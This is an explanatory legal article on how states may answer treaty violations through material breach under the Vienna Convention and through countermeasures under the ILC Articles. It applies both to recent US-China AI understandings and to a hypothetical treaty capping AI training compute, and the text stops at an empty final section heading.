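# Countermeasures and material breach: the legal grounds for answering a treaty violation, applied to AI agreements

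## What may a state do when another state breaks a treaty?

Material breach and countermeasures are the two main legal grounds on which a state may withhold what it owes under a treaty that another party has broken. Material breach belongs to the law of treaties, whose central text is the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Article 60 of the convention allows a state to suspend or end a treaty if another party has violated something essential to it. Countermeasures belong to the law of state responsibility, which governs what follows when a state breaks any international obligation. Its central text is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished in 2001 (the ILC Articles). A countermeasure is a temporary refusal to perform an obligation, meant to push the state that broke the law back into compliance. Governments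 have argued over both grounds in disputes about air routes, dams and weapons. A government that suspected cheating on an AI agreement would have to rely on the same rules.

Both grounds are exceptions to the rule that states must keep their treaties (*pacta sunt servanda*), which no government disputes. Under Article 26 of the Convention, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith.

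After a breach, a treaty stays in force for both sides until the wronged party invokes the breach, which Article 60 gives it the right to do. If a breach ended a treaty automatically, any party could claim that the other had cheated and leave on its own judgment alone, because most disputes between states never reach a court. A state that had tired of a treaty could also end it by breaking it on purpose. And long-running treaties collect small violations, such as a late report or a botched notice, that nobody wants to end the treaty.

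In 1977, Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary later abandoned its part of the works, and Czechoslovakia then diverted the river on its own. In its 1997 judgment in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case, the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, found that both had broken the treaty but that it was still in force.

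### Three kinds of answer

Suppose two neighbouring states, X and Y, have a treaty that lets each one's boats fish in the other's waters, and Y shuts X's boats out.

X's mildest response is retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no legal obligation, such as calling off a minister's visit. *Countermeasures*, the International Law Commission's commentary on this part of the ILC Articles, lists limits on normal diplomatic contacts, embargoes, and an end to voluntary aid as examples. X needs no legal ground for retorsion, and its motive does not matter. But an embargo is retorsion only if X has not promised Y open trade, and members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised each other a good deal of it.

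X may also suspend or end the fishing treaty under the law of treaties. While the treaty is suspended, X has no obligation to give Y's boats access. X can still demand compensation for the catch it has already lost.

A state that takes a countermeasure stops performing an obligation that remains in force. Suppose X and Y also have an aviation treaty, and X refuses landing rights to Y's airline until Y readmits the boats. X would normally be liable for breaching the aviation treaty. Y's earlier breach excuses X, provided that X is trying to make Y comply and meets the conditions in the ILC Articles, including proportionality and prior warning. Lawyers used to call such acts reprisals, a word they now mostly keep for armed conflict. Newspapers would probably call all of X's responses "sanctions", a term the Commission considers too imprecise to base rules on.

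### The legal force of the two texts

The Vienna Convention is itself a treaty, so it binds only the more than 110 states that have joined it. A UN conference adopted it on 22 May 1969, and it entered into force on 27 January 1980. Under Article 4, it covers only treaties that those states concluded after it had entered into force for them.

China joined the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1997. The Soviet Union joined in 1986, and Russia took over its membership. The United States signed in 1970 but is not a party, because the Senate never consented to ratification. The Convention itself would therefore not govern an AI treaty between the United States and China.

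Much of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies even to states that have not joined it, because it also exists as customary law. Customary rules bind all states because states follow them in the belief that the law requires it. The International Court of Justice wrote in its 1971 opinion on Namibia that the Convention's rules on ending a treaty for breach in many respects codified existing custom. In the Danube case, Article 4 kept the Convention from applying directly because Hungary and Czechoslovakia had joined it only after signing their 1977 treaty, so the court applied the rules on breach as custom. The US State Department has also long treated many of the Convention's provisions as custom. Procedural details, such as fixed notice periods, have a weaker claim to be custom than the basic right to respond to a material breach.

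The ILC Articles are not a treaty, so they have no parties. The UN General Assembly took note of them in December 2001 and commended them to governments. Their authority comes from courts and governments using them. In the Danube case, the court relied on an earlier draft when it set out the conditions for a lawful countermeasure. The *Countermeasures* text records that in 2005 a WTO panel hearing a dispute about Mexican taxes on soft drinks used the wording of Article 49 to support its own reading of a trade rule. It also records that the European Communities, a third party in that case, described the final Articles as a codification of customary law. The courts' and panels' reliance is better evidence than this description, because the European Communities were arguing a position.

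In 2001, while the Commission was finishing the Articles, the United States objected that several of the proposed restrictions on countermeasures had no basis in customary international law. A government that invokes the Articles today can be confident of the core rule that a countermeasure must respond to an actual wrongful act and aim at compliance, but it can expect disputes about the details. States can also agree on different rules by treaty, since the Commission wrote the provisions on countermeasures as a default.

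### Treaties and political commitments

All of this assumes a binding agreement. Article 2 of the Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", in one document or several, "whatever its particular designation". A document's title therefore doesn't decide whether it is a treaty, and even a memorandum or a set of minutes can be one. The test is whether the states meant to take on legal obligations, which a court judges from the words they used and the circumstances in which they agreed.

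A government can be bound by a document it did not intend as a treaty. In 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain signed minutes of a meeting about their territorial dispute. Bahrain's minister later said he had never intended to conclude a legally binding agreement. The International Court of Justice held in 1994 that the minutes were a binding agreement because they listed commitments to which both governments had consented.

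Drafters who want a treaty normally write "shall", call the states "parties", and add clauses on ratification, entry into force and withdrawal. The states then register the text with the UN, as the UN Charter requires for treaties. To avoid making a treaty, drafters write "will" or "intend to", or disclaim legal effect. The 35 states that signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War text on security and human rights in Europe, declared it ineligible for registration.

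A text without legal force is a political commitment. A state may stop honouring it at any time without a legal ground, because it creates no legal obligations, though the state may lose trust by doing so, sometimes a great deal. The lack of legal force also limits how X may respond if Y breaks the commitment. Y has committed no internationally wrongful act, which the Commission treats as a "fundamental prerequisite" for any countermeasure. X may answer with retorsion, but it may not withhold anything it owes Y under a treaty.

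### What the major powers have agreed on AI

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have a few understandings about AI, all of which appear to be political commitments.

The first came in May 2026, when the two heads of state met in Beijing and agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. More followed from Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States on 23 to 25 September. As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had produced no formal AI agreement. Within hours, both governments published lists of results that included AI, the White House in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs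 in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Both lists record a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents.

These texts are arguably binding. Both use the verb "agree". A treaty may consist of two related documents, and under Article 7 of the Convention a head of state can commit a country without producing any special authority. The texts could therefore still be a treaty despite the lack of a single signed page.

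The case against is much stronger. The ministry's heading is "Deliverables and Understandings", and the AI item comes between cooperation against narcotics and the arrival of two giant pandas at Zoo Atlanta. The two governments' wording also differs. In the American version the next exchange "will occur by November 2026", while the Chinese version has "in November 2026" (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported a White House announcement that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Berkowitz also noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

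The ministry's list has no clause on duration, withdrawal or disputes either. According to the list, the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so that more formal document, if concluded, will be a separate one. Even if a court found a legal duty in the September texts, it would be only to hold talks and set up a communication line, and neither government would gain much by suspending it.

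The November understanding on military AI is weaker still. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) cites his remarks but no joint text. Bessent gave the commitment two different scopes in one sentence, first saying it covered "any military decisions" and then describing a bar on autonomy in "major military actions", and a treaty drafter would have had to choose between them.

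In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control. The account does not mention a military agreement or a session of the dialogue planned for that month. An earlier promise was better documented, since both governments recorded in their own accounts of Xi's November 2024 meeting with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the 2026 understanding would work.

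An unwritten agreement can still have legal force. The Vienna Convention covers only written treaties, but under its Article 3 an agreement in another form keeps whatever legal force it has. In 1933 the predecessor of the International Court of Justice held Norway to an oral assurance that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat about Greenland. That assurance was definite, though, and Norway did not deny that the minister had given it. Bessent's summary is not a definite text, and Beijing has not visibly adopted it. Trump's rejection of global AI regulation at the same gathering, reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), also counts against any intention to be bound.

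Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint peace declaration in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists its subjects as UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, but not AI. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, so he was describing a political commitment.

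The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, opened a binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. The United States was among the first to sign, but China and Russia were not. The convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It excludes national defence and does not limit how powerful a model anyone may train.

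### The example agreement

No treaty between major powers yet limits the training of AI, so testing the rules takes an invented one. Two imaginary states, A and B, have signed and ratified a treaty with three obligations:

- Neither state may train an AI model, or let a company on its territory train one, with more than 10^27 computing operations.
- Each must declare its large computing clusters every quarter.
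- Each must admit up to 12 inspections a year.

The wording mentions companies because, under the general rules of state responsibility, a private firm's conduct is not normally attributed to its state. A cap that bound only the two governments would therefore leave out most of the developers who matter.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, a threshold one hundredth of this cap. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second and working at 40% of that rate, would need about 290 days to reach 10^27. Nobody can precisely determine from a finished model how many operations its training took, so without declarations and inspections the parties would have to trust each other to respect the cap. The declarations show where the computing capacity is, and the inspections test whether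 the declarations are true. The treaty has no clause on breach, withdrawal or disputes, so general international law governs those questions.

A's intelligence service now reports a 70% chance that a company in B has carried out an undeclared training run of 3 x 10^27 operations, three times the cap.

A could begin with retorsion, such as cancelling a round of talks or, if its trade treaties allow, tightening export licences for chips. (The US Commerce Department placed new restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, AsiaOne noted.) But A's government is considering four stronger responses: withholding its next quarterly declaration, refusing inspections, training a model above the cap itself, or ending the treaty. Each would depart from a promise to B, so none is retorsion and each needs a legal ground. A could try to justify any of the first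 three as either suspension or a countermeasure. It can end the treaty only under the law of treaties, because a countermeasure is temporary and leaves the treaty in force.

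## What counts as a material breach, and what does it permit?

A can end the treaty or suspend any part of it because of B's conduct only if that conduct is a material breach. For treaties between two states, Article 60(1) of the Vienna Convention lets one party "invoke the breach as a ground" for terminating the treaty or suspending it in whole or in part when the other commits a material breach. (Paragraph 2 has separate rules for treaties with more parties.) The example agreement has no clause on breach, but A still has this right. The International Court of Justice held in its 1971 Namibia opinion that a treaty's silence does not exclude the right, because the right comes from general international law.

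Paragraph 3 recognises two forms of material breach. One is a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow. B's government would repudiate the agreement if it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by it. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *In the Matter of an Arbitration under the Arbitration Agreement*, a 2016 award in a border dispute between Croatia and Slovenia, the arbitrators took repudiation to mean rejecting a treaty as a whole. Slovenia had broken the treaty but kept insisting that it applied, so it had not repudiated it. B would probably behave the same way, denying the training run or explaining it away.

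A would therefore have to show that B committed the other form of material breach by violating a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose" of the agreement.

If B has committed such a breach, A may suspend or terminate the treaty. Suspension frees both parties while it lasts, so if A suspends the training cap, B may lawfully exceed it too. A may suspend part of the treaty, but it may terminate only the whole. For example, A could stop admitting B's inspectors for a time, but it could not permanently end inspections and hold B to everything else. An early draft of this rule would have allowed partial termination. Grigory Tunkin, the Soviet member of the International Law Commission, objected that removing some provisions could completely change a treaty, and his American and Iraqi colleagues agreed, according to the Commission's *Summary record of the 692nd meeting*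 (1963). In the final text, the words "in whole or in part" apply only to suspension.

The phrase "invoke the breach as a ground" also limits A. The commentary in the International Law Commission's 1966 *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* explains that the Commission chose this wording to rule out a right to simply declare a treaty over. If B disputes that there was a breach, or that it was material, the two states must try to settle the disagreement peacefully.

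### Why "material" and not "fundamental"

When the Commission took up the subject, most lawyers already accepted that a violation could release the other party, but they disagreed about how serious the violation had to be. Some worried that a wronged state would have no remedy if it could not be released, since no authority enforced treaties. Others worried that governments would use a trivial or invented violation to escape a treaty they regretted. Past practice was little help, because most governments that had denounced a treaty for breach had really wanted to leave for other reasons.

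There was also little case law. In the 1920s Peru argued that it was no longer bound by a treaty promise to hold a plebiscite in the disputed provinces of Tacna and Arica, because Chile had prevented the vote. The arbitrator, US President Calvin Coolidge, rejected the argument. He held that administrative abuses could end such an agreement only if they were serious enough to frustrate its purpose.

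Gerald Fitzmaurice, the British lawyer who led the Commission's work on treaties in the late 1950s, was among those who feared that states would abuse the right to terminate a treaty over a breach. He proposed that only a "fundamental breach" should justify termination, meaning one that went to "the root or foundation of the treaty relationship". The breach also had to amount to a denial of the obligation, and it had to either destroy the treaty's value for the other side, defeat the treaty's purposes, or show that nobody could trust the guilty party to carry it out.

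His successor, Waldock (1963), in *Second report on the law of treaties*, thought this test was rather strict. The word "fundamental" might suggest that only provisions about a treaty's central purpose counted, and Waldock pointed out that a state may have joined because of a secondary provision. His example was a clause requiring the parties to take disputes to arbitration. In a fishing treaty, for instance, a state may have agreed to quotas only because an arbitrator would enforce them. If the other party then refuses to arbitrate, that state loses its reason for agreeing. Waldock preferred "material", which covers provisions of this kind.

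He was widening the range of provisions whose breach could count as material, but his draft still required a breach "so substantial as to be tantamount to setting aside" the provision. Herbert Briggs, the American member of the International Law Commission, still complained at its meeting of 4 June 1963 that part of the definition would cover almost any breach. Briggs would have allowed a state only to suspend a treaty, and only until a court had ruled.

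The Commission kept Waldock's word "material" but shortened his definition, dropping the phrase "so substantial". Its 1966 commentary still records that the members were "unanimous" that the right must be limited to serious breaches. In the treaty text that states adopted three years later, only the word "material" suggests seriousness, and the definition of that word doesn't mention it.

### Can a slight violation be material?

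Suppose a treaty limits each side to 100 missiles and one side builds 101. The limit is plainly an essential provision, but whether the extra missile is a material breach depends on how one reads paragraph 3.

Read literally, the definition covers even a minor violation of an essential provision, because "essential" describes the provision and no word describes the violation. This is the result Briggs feared, and the loss of Waldock's phrase makes it harder to avoid. The arbitrators in the Croatian case also began with the literal reading, observing that the paragraph does not refer to the intensity or gravity of the breach. This reading is practical for arms control because the parties never have to argue about how serious a violation must be, a question that can be hard to settle. According to a compilation by AALCO, an intergovernmental legal body of Asian and African states, Ceylon warned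 at the UN in 1967 that it would often be difficult to determine whether a breach was material.

The stricter reading requires a serious violation as well as an essential provision. Its best support is the Commission's unanimity in 1966. The American Law Institute's 1987 restatement of US foreign relations law requires a "significant" violation, and *Material Breach and its Exception* (Chatinakrob, 2018) concludes from Waldock and later commentators that a trivial breach of an essential provision may not be enough. The stricter reading also fits the reason for having a threshold. If one extra missile could end the missile treaty, a state that wanted to leave could use a counting error as grounds.

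The International Court of Justice has never settled the point, though its cases lean towards the stricter reading. The Namibia opinion concerned a territory that the League of Nations had entrusted to South Africa after the First World War, to govern for the benefit of its inhabitants. The UN General Assembly ended that mandate in 1966, but South Africa refused to leave. The court treated the Assembly's decision as a lawful response to a "deliberate and persistent violation of obligations" that had destroyed the purpose of the relationship. That describes an extreme case and doesn't establish the minimum for a material breach. Fitzmaurice, by then a judge, dissented, arguing, as Chatinakrob recounts, that disputing whether an obligation exists is different from repudiating it.

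In 2011 the court dealt with a far less serious violation. Greece had promised its northern neighbour, now called North Macedonia, not to object if it joined international organisations under a provisional name. In 2008 Greece objected to its joining NATO. When North Macedonia sued, Greece replied that it had been responding to material breaches of the same agreement. The International Court of Justice's *Application of the Interim Accord of 13 September 1995* (2011) found only one of the alleged breaches proven. In 2004 North Macedonia's army had used a symbol that the agreement banned, and had stopped that year after Greece complained. The court held that this incident could not count as a material breach. It also found that Greece had not shown any connection between the symbol and its objection four years later. The court did not explain whether the ban was inessential or the violation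 too slight, so each side of the debate can cite the ruling.

The fullest discussion of material breach is in the arbitration between Croatia and Slovenia, which agreed in 2009 to let a tribunal settle their border. In July 2015 newspapers published recorded conversations in which Slovenia's representative and the arbitrator Slovenia had appointed discussed the tribunal's deliberations. About a week later, Croatia gave notice that it was ending the agreement. The Permanent Court of Arbitration tribunal found Slovenia responsible for a "blatant violation" of the rules. But it held that a breach justifies termination only if it defeats the treaty's object and purpose, and that this one had not, because the tribunal could still decide the border fairly. The arbitrator had resigned, new members had joined, and the two documents he had circulated contained nothing that was not already in the parties'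 arguments. Croatia therefore had no right to end the agreement.

That test is stricter than the text of Article 60, which sets the same threshold for suspension and termination. The tribunal addressed only termination, so a state could argue that a less serious breach is enough for suspension. The award is also an awkward precedent because the arbitrators were deciding whether their own proceedings could be rescued. In its *Press release on the Arbitral Tribunal's decision concerning legal implications*, the Croatian Ministry of Foreign and European Affairs called the award a missed opportunity and maintained that Slovenia had made the agreement's purpose unattainable. Still, a government planning to terminate a treaty should assume that a court would ask how much damage the breach had done and whether anyone had repaired it.

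### Why Hungary could not end the Danube treaty

Hungary's attempt to end its 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia failed for reasons that had little to do with how serious the breach was. The treaty provided for a joint system of dams, locks and power stations on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest. A dam at Dunakiliti, in Hungary, would send water into a canal on Czechoslovak territory and through a 720-megawatt power station at Gabčíkovo. A smaller, 158-megawatt station would operate downstream at Nagymaros, in Hungary. The two states would share the costs and the electricity equally.

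Work began in 1978. The project came under intense criticism in Hungary, and the government suspended construction at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned the site that October. Czechoslovakia then chose a way to run Gabčíkovo without Hungarian help. Its plan, "Variant C", was a dam on its own territory that would divert the Danube about 10 kilometres upstream of Dunakiliti. Building started in November 1991. Hungary demanded a halt while the European Communities mediated, and Czechoslovakia refused. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that the treaty would end six days later. Czechoslovakia dammed the river that October. Slovakia inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia split up, and agreed with Hungary in 1993 to take it to court.

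Hungary defended its termination of the treaty on five grounds, including material breach. The International Court of Justice rejected them all in *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). It held, for instance, that a state of necessity may excuse a government for not performing a treaty during an emergency, but that the treaty survives and binds again afterwards.

Hungary's claim of material breach failed first on timing. Hungary terminated the treaty in May 1992, but Czechoslovakia did not break it until it diverted the river that October. Building the dam beforehand was not unlawful, even though everybody knew what it was for. A could make the same mistake. A company in B that assembles an enormous cluster of chips has not yet exceeded the cap, however obvious its plans are. On a cluster of 100,000 chips like the one described earlier, a run of 3 x 10^27 operations would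 take about two years and five months, and it would pass the cap only after about 290 days. Until then, A could complain that B had failed to declare the cluster, but not that anyone had broken the cap.

Hungary had also accused Czechoslovakia of violating other treaties and general international law. The court held that only a material breach of the treaty itself gives a right to terminate it, though violations of other rules may justify countermeasures. If B stole trade secrets from A's laboratories or broke a trade agreement, A could not end the AI treaty for that reason.

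The court also found that Hungary had "prejudiced its right to terminate" by its own conduct, and said this would have been true even if Czechoslovakia had already violated an essential provision by May 1992. Czechoslovakia had turned to Variant C because Hungary had unlawfully stopped work on its share of the project. The court relied on a principle its predecessor had stated in 1927, that a party cannot take advantage of the other's failure to perform if its own illegal act prevented that performance.

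A state does not need a perfect record to invoke a breach. In the Danube case, Hungary's own breach had led to the one it invoked. If A once filed a declaration late, that did not cause a company in B to train an oversized model, so A should keep its rights. But if A had turned away B's inspectors for a year and B had closed its own sites in response, A would be in a position similar to Hungary's.

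Finally, Hungary argued that both sides had repudiated the treaty by their conduct, and that a treaty between two states ends when both repudiate it. The court rejected this too. The parties had carried out much of the treaty at great cost over many years, and the judges feared the precedent of letting one state set such a treaty aside because neither had complied. The two states could still have ended it by agreement.

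### Losing the right by carrying on

Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state that knows the facts can no longer invoke a breach if it has expressly agreed that the treaty stays in force, or if its conduct shows that it has acquiesced in this. Waldock explained that without such a rule, a government could learn of a violation, continue "as if nothing had happened", and bring it up years later when it wanted to leave the treaty for a quite different reason.

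Waldock's draft would have taken away the right to invoke a breach from any state that, after learning of the breach, accepted benefits or enforced obligations under the treaty. Article 45 contains no such automatic bar. This helps A, which will want to keep inspecting B's data centres while it investigates, and could hardly do so if each inspection weakened its claim.

The Convention sets no time limit, so how long A may wait is uncertain. It would be unwise for A to rely on the argument that a 70% estimate is not yet knowledge of the facts and that it therefore cannot yet have acquiesced. A could instead send B a short diplomatic note saying that it has concerns about a possible breach and reserves its rights under Article 60. Such a note has little downside and makes acquiescence difficult to prove. Greece's experience suggests that a government that waits four years may also have trouble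 showing that the old violation was its real reason for acting.

### Provisions that protect people

Under paragraph 5 of Article 60, a state may not respond to a breach by suspending or terminating provisions for "the protection of the human person" in treaties of a humanitarian character, in particular those that forbid reprisals against protected people. Switzerland proposed this paragraph at the conference that adopted the Convention, with the Geneva Conventions on the victims of war in mind. If one army mistreats its prisoners, the other may not suspend its duty to treat prisoners decently, because those prisoners would suffer for what their government did. Alfred Verdross, an Austrian member of the International Law Commission, had made the same point in 1963 about the Red Cross conventions of 1929 and 1949.

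Lawyers disagree about what counts as a treaty of "humanitarian character", especially whether the phrase covers human rights treaties. B might argue that it covers the training cap because the cap protects humanity from dangerous AI. This argument is weak because it would apply equally to any disarmament treaty, and the International Law Commission used disarmament treaties as its example of agreements that a party must be able to suspend when another party arms itself. A clause in an AI treaty that protected particular people, such as a ban on using AI to select prisoners of war for ill-treatment, would much more plausibly be exempt from suspension.

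### The example agreement

The alleged run of 3 x 10^27 operations is the easiest case. The cap is the reason the treaty exists, and a run three times its size is a serious violation on any reading. If A can prove the run took place, it has established a material breach. B has two serious answers. First, it may say that it did not "let" the company exceed the cap, as the treaty forbids, because the company deceived B's government as well as A's. That defence gets weaker the larger the cluster and the longer the run, since a government that honestly declares its computing clusters every quarter has to know where they are. Second, B may offer to delete the model, punish the company and open the site to inspectors. Under the test in the Croatian award, this remedy might save the treaty from termination, provided A could be confident that no copies of the model survived. A would then do better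 to suspend the treaty than to terminate it.

Refusing an inspection can be just as serious. Inspections are ancillary in Waldock's sense, since they serve the treaty's purpose but aren't the purpose itself. But A agreed to limit its own companies only because it could check on B's, and without inspections it has only B's word and its own intelligence gathering. The duty to admit inspectors is therefore an essential provision, and so is the duty to declare clusters, on which the inspections depend. The UN Security Council took a similar view in 2002, when it declared Iraq in "material breach" of its disarmament obligations, in particular because Iraq had failed to cooperate with weapons inspectors. Those obligations came from the Council's own resolutions rather than an ordinary treaty, but the same reasoning applies.

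A single refusal may or may not be material. If B turns inspectors away because of a fire at the site and admits them the following week, the inspection system still works. But if B keeps them out of the building where A suspects the run took place, that refusal defeats the purpose of inspections, even if B allows the other eleven inspections that year.

The two readings of paragraph 3 give different answers for a run 2% over the cap. On the cluster described earlier, the excess is about six days of computing. Read literally, the definition makes this a material breach, and A could add that tolerating overruns effectively raises the limit. On the stricter reading, which is better supported, a single small overrun is not enough, particularly if it is within the error of the estimate. A series of deliberate small overruns would be different, because persistence and intent were part of what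 made South Africa's conduct in Namibia so grave.

A declaration that is complete and accurate but a week late is a breach, though almost certainly not a material one. This case is the best argument against the literal reading, which would let A end the whole treaty over the delay. A declaration that leaves out a large cluster could be a material breach even if it arrives on time.

A therefore probably has no right under the law of treaties to withhold anything in response to the late declaration or the 2% overrun. In 2011 Greece tried to justify withholding performance under an older doctrine, the *exceptio non adimpleti contractus*, which says that a party need not perform towards another that has failed to perform. The International Court of Justice found that Greece had not met its own conditions for the doctrine and declined to decide whether it was still law. Judge Bruno Simma, writing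 separately, would have held that it was not, because he considered Article 60 a complete account of what treaty law allows after a breach. If he is correct, a state that wants to withhold performance over a minor breach has to rely on countermeasures.

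## What are countermeasures, and how do they differ from suspending a treaty?

A countermeasure is an excuse for conduct that would otherwise be illegal. If A turns away B's inspectors as a countermeasure, it accepts that it owes B the inspection but argues that B broke the law first. Under Article 22 of the ILC Articles, the refusal is excused "if and to the extent that" it meets the conditions for a countermeasure. The other excuses in the Articles include self-defence and *force majeure* (an irresistible or unforeseen event that makes performance impossible). All these excuses work much like defences in a national court. As the International Law Commission (2007) noted in its yearbook for 2001, a state that relies on one of them has to justify its conduct. A would therefore have to show that B had broken the law.

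### Breach, target and purpose

Article 49 sets the main conditions. The first is that an earlier wrongful act injured the responding state. The act can be minor, and it can breach customary law rather than a treaty, but it must be B's own. An oversized training run by a private company counts only if B broke its promise not to "let" the company carry it out. If A is mistaken about whether B committed a wrongful act, A has no excuse for failing to perform its own obligations.

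A must also direct the measure against B alone. In the *Cysne* arbitration of 1930, Germany could not use Britain's violations of the laws of war to excuse sinking a Portuguese ship, because Portugal had done nothing wrong. The measure may still have side effects on other states. In *Countermeasures*, the Commission gives the example of a state that closes its territory to another's transit traffic. The closure may harm third countries that used the route, but they can complain only if they had their own right to use it.

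Article 49 permits countermeasures only to induce B to meet its legal obligations after a breach, which are to stop the violation if it is continuing and to repair the harm. A may therefore press B to halt a training run that is still under way or, if the run is over, to make reparation, which here would presumably mean deleting the model. The Commission included reparation because a state could otherwise escape countermeasures by finishing its violation quickly.

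A would probably also want a guarantee that nobody in B would do the same again, but B's refusal to give one is a much weaker basis for a countermeasure. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that countermeasures would be justified against a state that had stopped its violation and offered compensation, if its only failure was refusing to apologize or provide some other symbolic remedy. It added that similar considerations apply to guarantees of non-repetition.

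States may not use countermeasures to punish or to gain an advantage. If A trained its own model above the cap, B could say that A simply wanted the model. A would have to explain how training it was supposed to make B comply.

In the 2011 case, Greece also defended its NATO objection as a countermeasure, but the defence failed because the objection lacked a permitted purpose. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 December 2011* (2011), the judges were not persuaded that Greece had objected in order to end the use of the banned symbol, which had already stopped. In *Separate opinion of Judge Simma* (2011), Simma was convinced that none of those responsible in Athens had thought of the objection as a response to a breach at the time, and that Greece's lawyers came up with the defence after North Macedonia sued. A should therefore state its reason when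 it acts.

Some lawyers have doubted that governments act for the permitted purpose. According to a United Nations summary record, one member of the Commission objected during the drafting of the Articles that countermeasures could be punitive and could serve a state's political or economic ends. That is surely true of some countermeasures, but the rule still matters because a tribunal can examine how a government designed a measure and who gained from it.

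### Mexico's sweetener tax

In 2002 Mexico introduced a 20% tax on soft drinks made with any sweetener other than cane sugar. The tax hurt producers of high-fructose corn syrup, including a Mexican business owned by Archer Daniels Midland and Tate & Lyle Ingredients Americas. The two companies took Mexico to arbitration under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Mexico replied that the tax was a countermeasure against the United States, which it accused of breaking NAFTA by keeping out Mexican sugar and obstructing the procedure for settling the sugar dispute.

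In *Archer Daniels Midland v. Mexico* (2007), the arbitrators accepted that a countermeasure could be a defence to an investor's claim. The United Nations' *Countermeasures in respect of an internationally wrongful act* quotes their condition that Mexico prove each requirement of customary law. Mexico could not prove the required purpose. The tribunal found that it had enacted the disputed tax to protect its own sugar industry, not to induce the United States to comply with NAFTA, and Mexico had to pay the companies about $33.5 million. When the same tax came before the WTO, the European Communities had noted another weakness, that it applied to products from every country and not only to American ones.

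A government that answered a breach by taxing or excluding foreign AI companies could easily have the same problem. If A shut B's AI services out of its market, A's own companies would take over their customers, and B would call the measure protectionism. Speeches in A's parliament about supporting the national AI industry would support that claim. A would have a better case if the measure named B's breach, applied only to B and lapsed when B complied.

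The companies might also have rights of their own. Corn Products International, another American company, challenged the same tax, and in 2008 its tribunal held that a countermeasure may harm a third party's interests but may not take away its rights. Because NAFTA gave investors rights separate from those of their governments, no American breach could excuse Mexico for violating them. The tribunal also rejected the defence because a countermeasure requires an established breach, and the arbitrators had no power to decide whether the United States had broken NAFTA when it was not a party to the case.

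The two tribunals disagreed about whether a countermeasure can defeat an investor's claim. Their disagreement would not matter under the example agreement, because A and B made their promises only to each other. If A stops admitting B's inspectors, no company has a claim, even if it loses business as a result. But suppose A and B also have an investment treaty, and A seizes a data centre that a company from B owns on A's territory. A might then have to compensate the company under the reasoning in *Corn Products*, even if B had plainly broken the cap.

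### The obligation remains in force

When a state takes a countermeasure, the obligation it stops performing is "not suspended, still less terminated", according to the commentary to Article 22. The obligation remains in force, and the state is excused from performing it only while it meets the conditions for countermeasures.

Suppose A suspends the inspection provisions under Article 60. Neither state then has to admit the other's inspectors, so A loses its access to B's data centres. If A instead refuses B's inspectors as a countermeasure, it can still demand entry to B's sites, because B's obligations continue. A lawful countermeasure is not a wrongful act, so B cannot lawfully respond with a countermeasure of its own. Similarly, if A stopped observing the training cap as a countermeasure, B would still be bound by it.

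Courts apply the two bodies of law to separate questions. In 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in a New Zealand harbour. France later agreed to keep two of the agents on a Pacific island for three years, but removed them early. The arbitrators who heard New Zealand's complaint in 1990 used the law of treaties to decide whether the agreement was still in force, and the law of state responsibility to decide whether France had an excuse for not performing it.

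| | Suspending or ending the treaty (Article 60) | Countermeasure (Articles 22 and 49) |
|---|---|---|
| **Breach needed** | A material breach of that treaty | Any breach of international law that injures the responding state |
| **What the state may withhold** | Obligations under the broken treaty, except humanitarian protections | Obligations owed to the accused state under any treaty or custom, except those listed in Article 50 |
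| **Duration** | Temporary for suspension, permanent for termination | Until the accused state complies |
| **Effect on the treaty** | Suspension frees both sides for a time, and termination frees them for good | The treaty stays in force and binds both sides |
| **If the responding state is wrong** | The treaty never stopped binding it, so it has committed a breach | It has no excuse, so it has committed a breach |

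As Simma observed, an outsider might find it hard to tell which ground a state is using. A's guards would turn the inspectors away in either case. A should therefore say which ground it is using, because B needs to know whether its own obligations continue.

### Minor breaches and other treaties

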